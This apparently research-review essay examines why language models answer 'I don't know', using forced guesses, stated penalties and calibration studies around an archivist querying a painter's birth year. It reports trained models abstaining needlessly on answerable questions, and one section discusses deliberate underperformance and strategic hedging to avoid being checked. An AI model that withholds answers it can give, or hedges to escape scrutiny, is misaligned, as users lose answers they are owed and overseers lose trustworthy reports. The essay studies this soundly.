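Steering can act as a forced guess without changing the prompt, which avoids the main objection to premise 1. When steered most strongly towards abstaining, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and was right on 59.2% of those. When steered most strongly towards answering, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. If its accuracy on the first group stayed the same, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. This is close to the 50% in the table, which was obtained by changing the prompt.

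It is less clear that the pattern represents confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups partly by how probable abstention was, so the pattern may also reflect a general tendency to abstain. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering. But that shift includes the change in the probability of option 5, which is almost the same as the outcome the analysis is meant to explain.

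In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions a model would answer. The models did not apply the thresholds literally. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was 46%. This threshold was about 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek. The first version of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

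Whether a model abstains may depend on more than the probabilities of its answers. After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose a phrase for its confidence, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the probability of the answer. The ratings and probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A model could therefore give one answer a high probability and still abstain because it rates its confidence in that answer as low. However, the ratings were worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

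*No Answer Needed* (2025) reports related evidence from questions without answer options. The study found a direction in models' internal activity that predicted, from the question alone, whether the answer would be correct. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that produced these replies were further towards the "incorrect" end of this direction than the questions the models answered incorrectly. This suggests that a model has very low confidence when it says "I don't know" despite pressure to answer. The result is weaker evidence about abstentions that a prompt has encouraged.

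### Answers that change when "I don't know" is available

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, tested whether a model keeps its answer when it can abstain. They asked four small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 100 four-option questions from each of four sets. They then asked each question again with "I don't know" added as an option at a random position. If the model gave any different answer, they treated the change as a sign of ignorance and recorded an abstention.

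The models themselves hardly ever abstained. Adding up the published counts for the 1,600 pairs of replies gives the following results.

| Reply after adding "I don't know" | Number | Original answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 1,129 | 71% |
| Different answer | 439 | 31% |
| "I don't know" | 32 | 34% |

The 2% abstention rate fits the low rates that Ling and colleagues found on four-option questions. When the models chose "I don't know", their original answers were right only 11 times out of 32 (34%). That is far below their overall accuracy of 60%, and the 95% interval of about 20% to 52% is compatible with random guessing. These small models show little sign of hidden knowledge, although 32 cases from several models are not much evidence.

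A changed answer was a more useful warning. Treating every change as an abstention removed half of the models' 644 wrong answers but only 16% of their 956 right ones. The other half of the wrong answers stayed the same, so an unchanged answer can still be false.

The experiment does not show that the option to abstain caused the changes, because inserting an option also moves some of the others to new letters, and language models can be sensitive to the order of options. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared their method with several other confidence signals, but they did not test a version with an irrelevant fifth option or one that repeated the first prompt. Either would have shown how many answers change without the option to abstain.

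### Forced answers to open questions

The painter's case is closer to an experiment in which a model answers an open question with "I don't know". *I-CALM* used questions from PopQA and followed every abstention with a request for a best guess. Each question had a known answer, and the prompts did not list possible answers. The paper reports how many questions each model answered without being forced, how many of those answers were wrong, and what share of all its correct answers, including forced guesses, were unforced. These three figures are enough to calculate how often a model's forced guesses were correct after it abstained.

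| Model and prompt | Abstentions | Accuracy when it answered | Forced accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 71% | 78% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini, full I-CALM prompt | 44% | 65% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 30% | 68% | 31% |

The full prompt included a request for a confidence score, a description of how the reply would be scored, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

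Under the simpler instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the correct answers it could give, so an archivist who accepted every "I don't know" would have lost those entries. But nearly two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong, so using them all would also have been a poor policy.

The two GPT-5 mini rows also show why a single figure for forced accuracy can mislead. A model that abstains more readily withholds some answers in which it is fairly confident, and these raise its forced accuracy. The same model can therefore seem to conceal a lot of knowledge or rather little on the same questions, depending on how strongly the prompt encourages abstention. The simpler instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions, so its forced accuracy would be almost the same as its accuracy on the whole set.

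Training a model to abstain can produce a much larger gap in accuracy between the questions it answers and those it abstains on. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B that searches for documents and learns to reply "unknown" when the documents don't contain the answer. It was right on 53.8% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 10.9% of those it abstained on and was then forced to answer. The paper concludes that the abstentions reflected genuine uncertainty about the evidence. Overruling this model's abstentions would add about eight wrong answers for every right one.

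Lucky guesses are much more common on the true-or-false logic problems than on open questions. An accuracy of 36% on forced guesses at open questions may therefore be stronger evidence of partial knowledge than 66% on the logic problems, unless many of the open questions have an easy default answer.

### Agreement among forced guesses

All of these studies measured whether forced answers were right. The painter's case raises the question of how often repeated forced answers agree after the model has said "I don't know". A limited search found no study that measured this for open questions. Ling and colleagues repeated their prompt, but they recorded whether the model abstained again. The *I-CALM* protocol elicits only one best guess after each abstention.

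A researcher could settle some of the dispute over the logic problems by collecting ten independent forced verdicts on each problem where a model had abstained. If the model knew 32% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, at least nine of the ten verdicts would agree on about 34% of the problems. If it instead had a 66% chance of being right on every problem, that would happen on only about 10%. Both accounts predict the same accuracy for single answers, so the existing data can't distinguish them.

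The closest evidence comes from the multiple-choice study. When a model chose "5" to abstain, it also gave some probability to each of the four answer options. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the most probable of these was the option the model had favoured when it could not abstain.

| Model | Same favourite when it answered | Same favourite when it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 66.9% |
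| DeepSeek 671B | 91.7% | 67.4% |
| Qwen 80B | 90.4% | 76.7% |

This partly supports premise 1. In most abstentions, the models favoured the same option as when they had to answer. This match was far more frequent than the 25% expected if the favourites were unrelated and evenly spread over the options. But the preference was less stable than on the questions the models answered. In roughly a quarter to a third of the abstentions, the forced answer differed from the one the model favoured when it abstained.

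## Why a model may hedge when its guesses agree

In most of the abstentions that Kumaran and colleagues recorded, the models still favoured the option they had chosen when forced to answer. Premise 3 is that such a hedge understates the model's belief. Whether that is true depends on why the model hedged, and there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
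|---|---|---|
| High answering threshold | Abstention rises with the cost of a wrong answer | Abstention stays the same whatever the cost |
| Cue in the prompt | Rewording the prompt changes the abstention rate but not the favoured answer | Abstention survives rewording |
| Caution learned in training | The model abstains even on questions it can answer reliably | Abstention closely follows confidence |
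| Doubt about the favoured answer | The model rates its own answer as unlikely to be right | It rates the answer highly and still abstains |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Abstention rises when someone will check the answer, even if the scoring is the same | The prospect of a check makes no difference |

More than one of these may apply to the same reply. A prompt that recommends caution, for instance, could work by raising the threshold.

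### A high answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold is 90%. In general, a model with confidence p should abstain when the penalty c is greater than p/(1 − p). A model that is 85% confident in the answer 1931 should therefore abstain when the penalty is more than about 5.7 points. At 66% confidence, which matches the average accuracy of the forced answers in the logic experiments, it should abstain when the penalty is more than about 1.9 points.

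Suppose the archive deducts 9 points for a false date. A model with 85% confidence would then score 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.5 points, on average by answering. Abstaining is an honest decision, and the model is as confident in 1931 as it was before. "I don't know" misleads the archivist only if they read it as a report of belief, because it then suggests that the model has no candidate. "I am not sure enough to say" would be more accurate. Even then, the archivist would need to know the threshold to conclude that the model's confidence is below 90%.

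In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained several versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty under this scoring rule, on difficult mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from their results, compares each version with the one that had no penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Withheld answers that would have been right |
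|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | about 16% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | about 75% |

The last column is approximate because the versions may also differ in mathematical ability. On average, abstaining was justified for both cautious versions, since 16% is below 50% and 75% is below 91%. Their "I don't know" replies looked the same to a user, even though most of the withheld answers were wrong for one version and correct for the other.

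A fixed confidence and a fixed threshold would produce the same decision every time. The painter's model abstained in 14 of 20 replies, so if a threshold explains this, the confidence, the threshold, or both must vary between runs. Its confidence would usually be just below the threshold.

### Why common scoring favours guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing after training. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

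This argument explains missing hedges better than unnecessary ones. If such tests were the only influence on the model asked about the painter, it would have answered "1931" every time, so something else must have made it abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although their paper lists it as 2. Some school examinations have used similar penalties. When the rule is unstated, no single model can be best under every penalty, because heavier penalties favour more cautious models. A model that is told the rule could adjust how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets,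 without asking the model for a probability.

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the scoring as 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. The threshold is again t, because answering earns p points on average.

### Varying the stated penalty

Stating different penalties for the same question can also help distinguish a threshold from a fixed habit. A model that is 85% confident the answer is 1931 should give that year when the stated threshold is 50% or 75% and abstain when it is 90%, while one that hedges out of habit would abstain at all three. The test also works on individual questions, because a model that follows the rule and has stable beliefs will never decline a question at 50% and answer it at 90%.

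If abstention doesn't change with the number in the prompt, the model may still be applying a threshold it acquired in training. It would then mainly decline the questions it was least confident about, whereas a habit unrelated to confidence would affect all questions alike. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts abstention, which favours some kind of threshold in the models they tested.

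Tests of stated rules have had mixed results. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. Abstention also rose with the stated threshold in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so the best one should have had a probability of at least 25%, unless the model assigned some probability to none of them being right. GPT-4o therefore abstained much more often than the instruction required.

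In other experiments, the penalty for a wrong answer hardly affected how often models abstained. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. They tested models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same in 11 frontier models, which typically abstained less than 1% of the time at penalties of up to 100 points.

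Wang and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence and applied the threshold to it afterwards. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, where always abstaining scores 0. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. They all still scored below zero, partly because they were overconfident. This is good evidence of a fixed habit of answering, but it doesn't explain why a model would hedge when its guesses agree.

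Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and these abstained more often. They answered short factual questions under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, the opposite of what the rule requires. On average, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on 13.5% of the questions.

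These models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own confidence. To check, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. This rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the probability and the rule, with no question or answer. Qwen3-14B, a larger model that Moon tested separately, scored 0.46 when shown its own answer. Yet the same increase in the threshold raised its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points, even when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. A model can therefore partly apply the rule when it is given a probability without applying it when it answers ordinary questions.

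### A cue in the prompt

Moon found that a single line of text had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

Even without a scoring rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. It names abstention as an acceptable reply and also restricts the form of the reply. The restriction probably didn't cause the increase, because a request for brevity lowered abstention. When Moon told the models they could abstain but gave no threshold, they abstained on 55% of the questions. Ling and colleagues had also found that an extra answer option could increase abstention, but only on some kinds of question.

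Many of the abstentions were unnecessary under the stated rule. At a threshold of 50%, the models that saw the "I abstain" line answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. When Moon told them never to abstain, they were right on about 47% of all the questions. If they were equally accurate on that 7% in both conditions, about 45% of the withheld answers would have been right.

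That average is below the threshold, but it includes many answers well above it. Moon estimated each answer's probability of being correct by taking the model's own judgement of that probability, P(True), and adjusting it to match actual accuracy. Keeping only the answers with estimates above 50% left 46% of the questions answered, with 71% accuracy. The adjustment used the correct answers to the same questions, so an archivist couldn't do the same for undocumented painters. An adjustment based on other questions was less dependable. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than always abstaining.

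The plain question about the painter's birth year does not mention abstaining, so a cue to abstain would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question). An archivist who uses a commercial service may never see the system prompt.

### Caution learned in training

Two papers from 2024 describe training models to admit ignorance. *R-Tuning* based its training examples on what a model appeared to know and taught it to express uncertainty about the rest. *Alignment for Honesty* trained models to decline questions they could not answer. It also measured a side effect it called over-conservativeness, using the share of the questions a model answered correctly before training that it declined afterwards.

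Moon found an extreme case of this side effect in OLMo 3 7B. Moon trained the model on 2,276 trivia questions, some of them with a stated threshold of 50% or 90%. The training examples included an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence exceeded the threshold. Moon then tested the model at 75%, a threshold absent from training. The trained model declined to answer 94 to 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an adjusted confidence above 75%, although the stated rule called for answering them.

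The training examples may be the cause. Only 3.3% of those at the 90% threshold contained an answer, so most examples with a high number in the prompt were abstentions. A later version trained on four thresholds behaved more consistently, answering 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The same two-threshold training also worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at 75% than it would have by always abstaining, though Moon trained it only once.

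OLMo's learned caution was easy to remove. At 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%. Abstention learned in training may therefore depend on a cue, and rewording a prompt can't always distinguish the two explanations.

Heavy penalties can also teach a model to abstain too much. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 points, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, for a score of zero. A version trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when they scored it with the penalty of 20. The model could therefore have learned to answer many puzzles reliably enough to justify the risk. Even the version trained with a penalty of 10 went through a stage of declining 97% of the easy puzzles before returning to about 10%.

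### Doubt about the favoured answer

A model can prefer one answer to all the others and still rate it as doubtful. If someone asked the model in the painter example whether "1931" was correct, it might put the chance at 40%. Kumaran and colleagues found signs of this gap between preference and confidence when they had models rate their own answers.

If this kind of doubt drives abstention, a model should decline the answers it rates lowest. Moon compared each model's abstentions with the same number of answers chosen for having the lowest P(True). The models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than this rule would have, so their decisions did not simply follow their own ratings. But Moon regards the comparison as fragile. The difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the 12 versions and also depended on who or what graded the replies.

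A model's rating of its own answer can also be needlessly pessimistic. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded 65% or, in a second test, 85%. They first based the estimate on the model's own P(True), adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, and then took it from a version of the model they had trained to judge answers.

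| Source of the estimate | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Questions with a right answer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | about 16% |
| The trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | about 26% |

Both methods judged the same answers, so relying on the model's own ratings had meant withholding many right answers that a better judge could recognise. The improvement only partly carried over to NQ-Open, another set of questions, where the trained judge beat the original ratings but still scored below always abstaining. Terven and colleagues also tried several ways of training the model to make the decision itself, but none of the changes they compared produced consistent gains.

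### Hedging to avoid scrutiny

A model might also hedge to avoid being proved wrong. Someone can check "1931" and find it wrong, but "I don't know" gives them nothing to refute. Researchers have shown in constructed tests that some models can underperform on purpose when the prompt gives them a reason to, so strategic hedging is possible in principle. Those tests are not evidence that ordinary hedges about factual questions are strategic. The experiments on stated penalties can't tell us whether they are, because they varied the penalty for a mistake but not the chance that someone would notice it.

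A direct test would keep the scoring rule the same and tell the model, in half of the prompts, that an archivist will check its answer against the parish register. An increase in abstention would fit strategic hedging, but it would also fit an ordinary confidence threshold if the model treats the warning as a sign that mistakes are heavily penalized. Questions that the model almost always gets right would be more informative. At 99% confidence, abstaining makes sense only if a mistake loses more than 99 points. If the warning made the model abstain on these questions too, a threshold would be an unlikely explanation.

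Training can also produce evasive replies without any strategy. The logic-puzzle model that always abstained could never be shown to be wrong, but it abstained only because abstaining had scored better in training than its mistakes did. Its replies alone would look the same as a deliberate refusal to commit.

### Why the guesses agree anyway

A high threshold, a cue and learned caution can all leave the model's preferred answer unchanged. A larger penalty for wrong answers affects whether 1931 is worth giving, but not which year is most likely. A cue or training method that makes "I don't know" more probable may lower the probability of every year by the same proportion. The replies about the painter fit this pattern, since "1931" was about as common among the years the model gave without being forced as among its forced guesses.

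A model's guesses can also agree when it doubts its favoured answer. Suppose the model is 40% confident in 1931 and spreads the other 60% evenly over 30 other years, at 2% each. If it drew its guesses in proportion to its confidence, about 8 of 20 would be "1931". But the prompt asks for its best guess, and a model that followed this instruction exactly would say "1931" all 20 times. The agreement would then show only that 1931 seemed more likely to the model than any other year, and the model could still seriously doubt it.

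If a model is hedging strategically, its guesses may or may not agree. It could hide the date by giving a different false year each time it had to answer. Its guesses would agree on 1931 only if it answered honestly whenever it couldn't hedge.

The archivist therefore can't learn why the model hedged by collecting more forced guesses, and the reason matters for premise 3. If the model hedged because its threshold for answering is high, the hedge reflects a decision and does not misstate the model's belief. If it hedged because of a cue or learned caution, the hedge may well understate that belief. If it hedged because it doubts the favoured answer, the agreement may overstate its confidence, and the hedge could be the better guide. The archivist would learn more by asking the model to rate "1931", or by repeating the plain question and adding that mistakes carry no penalty, although Moon's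 results suggest that the new wording could itself change the reply.

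## When agreement predicts accuracy, and how training changes it

Premise 4 is that an answer the model believes strongly is likely to be true. An archivist who sees 17 matching guesses out of 20 would like to give "1931" roughly an 85% chance of being right. That estimate is reasonable for some language models but much too high for others, depending largely on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

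### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define the property the archivist needs, semantic calibration, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample many answers to each question at a temperature of 1, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share (the answer concentration) as the model's confidence. They mark the most common answer right or wrong. The model is semantically calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the most common answer is right at the matching rate, such as 70% of the time among questions with 70% confidence.

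The definition covers only the top answer. Even if "1931" is right as often as its share of the guesses would predict, "1932", with 10% of the guesses, may not be right 10% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration for every possible answer too strong a property to expect.

Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual formula, which sorts N questions into bins by confidence:

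ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of questions in bin m. If a model is 85% confident on every question and right on 65% of them, the error is 0.20. The error depends partly on bin width, so Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version without sharp bin boundaries.

### Why pretraining might produce it

A base model has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. Pretraining minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually comes next. The loss has no term for confidence in an answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining still produces calibration, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with a simple change.

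Suppose that on some set of questions the most common answer has a share c of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Call that accuracy a. Now multiply the probability of every reply that gives the top answer by e^τ, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The average loss changes by

ΔL(τ) = ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss if the share exceeds the accuracy, and a slightly positive τ lowers it if the share is below the accuracy. If the two are equal, changing τ can't lower the loss. In the example, the best τ brings the share down to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

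Nakkiran and colleagues prove this link in general. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no reweighting of this kind, based only on its confidence, can lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

They next assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused, so any reweighting the model could easily learn has already happened. Earlier mathematical work supports a weaker claim of this type, but nobody has proved the assumption for language models as developers train them. It does fit the way developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. They often train image classifiers well past that point, which Nakkiran and colleagues offer as the reason some classifiers are badly overconfident.

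It remains to say when the reweighting is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to produce fewer replies that end in "1931" it has to adjust its very first token. Let p be the original probability of a token, and g the probability that a reply continuing from that token will give the top answer. The new probability must be proportional to

p × (1 − g + g e^τ)

The model therefore needs the value of g before it has written the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities if these values of g were available, so the model could represent the change simply. They do not prove that training would find it.

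Their main prediction is therefore that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. They also assume that the questions resemble the training text, and expect calibration to fail on, for example, collections of common misconceptions.

Anyone can check the prediction's condition without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For each model, they trained a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, to produce those answers directly from the questions. The models whose answers the adapter predicted well were also better calibrated. An archivist with a base model could run the same check on undocumented painters, although results from one model family and one set of questions are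 weak evidence that it would work there.

### Tests on base models

In the full study, the researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition mathematics. Each prompt began with five worked examples, all answered with a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question and tested up to 10,000 questions per dataset.

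Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a word or a sentence, as the theory predicts, and it varied little with the model's ability. A small base model gets fewer questions right than a large one, but its samples also agree less. This is encouraging for premise 4, because the models weren't trained to make agreement match accuracy.

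The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition problems show how quickly this can change. "Tuned" here means instruction-tuned.

| Version and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
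| Tuned, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.94 is possible only if the samples nearly always agree and the agreed answer is nearly always wrong. This result is so extreme that formatting may have contributed to it. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded such replies on mathematics questions, so the remaining replies may be unusual. The errors of about 0.5 for full sentences are harder to attribute to formatting.

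### What instruction tuning does

The loss argument applies to pretraining and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, but not to training that maximises a reward. Suppose a model assigns 1931 a 60% chance of being right and 1932 a 40% chance, and earns one point for a right answer. If it draws its answers in those proportions, its expected score is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52 points. If it always answers "1931", its expected score is 0.60. The reward therefore favours complete agreement, even though the chance that "1931" is right is still 60%.

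Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the third version, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third version also had direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The comparison covers only one model family, but it suggests that the training objective affects calibration more than the chat format does. Across the whole study, miscalibrated tuned models were usually overconfident.

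*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, examined models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies based on people's preferences. The models' probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. In the painter example, if each guess is a single token, that temperature would lower a share of 85% to about 57%. It would lower a share of 98%, with the remaining 2% on one other year, to about 83%.

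Raising the temperature to 2.5 worked because the training had mostly exaggerated existing preferences. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change could not repair, and the methods have become much more intensive since 2022. Finding the right temperature also requires knowing the correct answers. A temperature that high is also likely to garble answers longer than a few words.

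The archivist can't easily look up how well calibrated a current model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though the GPT-4 report had included some. They describe this check as an illustration, not a full survey. They also cite evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when the user supplies it. Forcing several guesses within one conversation might therefore produce agreement that separate conversations would not.

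### When reasoning makes agreement too low

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened the calibration of base models, but in the opposite direction. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

If each chain of thought has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the failures come from slips at different points, the wrong answers will be scattered. With 50 samples, the right answer will then win the vote nearly every time. The confidence is 60%, the accuracy is close to 100%, and the calibration error is about 0.40. The vote removes the slips, which is also why self-consistency works so well on arithmetic.

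The same 60% would mean something different if it came from a base model that answers directly. The spread of that model's answers reflects doubt about which one is right, and taking a vote doesn't remove that doubt. The theory predicts this difference, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer beforehand.

Agreement among reasoned answers can understate or overstate a model's accuracy. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition problems. An archivist whose model reasons before answering would need to test it on painters with known dates to find out whether its agreement is too low or too high.

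### Calibration on the questions a model hedges on

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so even a calibrated model may be miscalibrated on a subset of them. The archivist wants to rely on calibration for one such subset, the questions about painters where the model hedged.

Suppose that for each of 1,000 painters, the model's most common guess makes up 85% of its guesses, and that this guess is right for 850 of them. When asked the plain question, the model gave an answer for 800 painters and said "I don't know" for the other 200. If its most common guess is right for 720 of the first group, it is right for only 130 of the second. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but in the second group 85% agreement goes with 65% accuracy.

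Agreement is equally trustworthy for hedged and unhedged answers only if answers with the same agreement are equally likely to be right, whether or not they are hedged. This is a strong condition. Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers were wrong much more often than unhedged ones, which is a reason for caution, but they didn't measure agreement. If the hedged answers in their study also varied more from sample to sample, agreement might account for the difference.

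Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives some reason to expect calibration on the questions a model hedges on. They extend it to several sets of questions and conclude that a base model should be calibrated on each set separately if it can also easily recognise which set a question belongs to. They use this to explain why one model can be calibrated on both trivia and arithmetic. A model that hedges must be responding to something in the question or in its own processing, so it may be able to recognise the questions it hedges on. But much of the hedging in chat models comes from later training, where the argument about pretraining loss no longer holds.

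Nakkiran and colleagues' definition also assumes that a model gives each answer at a rate equal to its confidence in that answer. Asking for a best guess can break that assumption, as in the earlier example of a model that answers "1931" every time with only 40% confidence.

The archivist can measure this by selecting painters with documented dates for whom the model hedged and then gave the same date in about 85% of its forced guesses, and counting how many of those dates are right. With 200 such painters and 130 correct dates, the 95% interval for the accuracy would be about 58% to 71%, which excludes 85%. The main weakness is that painters with documented dates are probably better known than the others, so the model may be less accurate on the ones the archive needs.

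### Agreement across different wordings

The painter's 20 forced guesses all answered the same prompt. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model can give quite different distributions of answers to two questions that mean the same thing. They propose spreading the samples over several paraphrases. One paraphrase might ask who succeeded Arthur Balfour as prime minister, and another who held the office after him.

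Suppose the archivist words the question about the painter in four ways and collects five guesses for each. Three wordings produce "1931" every time and the fourth always produces "1928". Each wording on its own shows perfect agreement, but the pooled share of "1931" is 75%. Cox and colleagues separate the variation within each wording from the variation between wordings:

total variance = average variance within wordings + variance between wordings

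They compute these variances from numerical representations of the answers' meanings. In a simplified version that treats each year as a separate dimension, the total variance is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375, all of which comes from the change in wording.

They tested the idea on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In the basic comparison, they took either six answers to one wording or one answer to each of six paraphrases. They report that paraphrasing improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but they measured calibration by AUROC, so their result doesn't show whether 85% agreement means 85% accuracy.

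Paraphrases may be especially useful for a tuned model. If reward training has removed nearly all the variation in answers to a single wording, the remaining signs of doubt may appear only when the wording changes. The archivist could also use paraphrases to test for belief as defined so far, which requires a model to favour the same answer across different ways of asking.

### Training a model to agree with itself

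Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise agreement as a side effect, whereas test-time reinforcement learning uses agreement as the reward. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for questions without supplied answers. For each question, the model produces 64 answers, and a program treats the most common one as correct. It gives a reward of 1 to answers that match and 0 to the rest, then adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more probable. Zuo and colleagues used only 32 of the 64 answers for the adjustment, to save computation.

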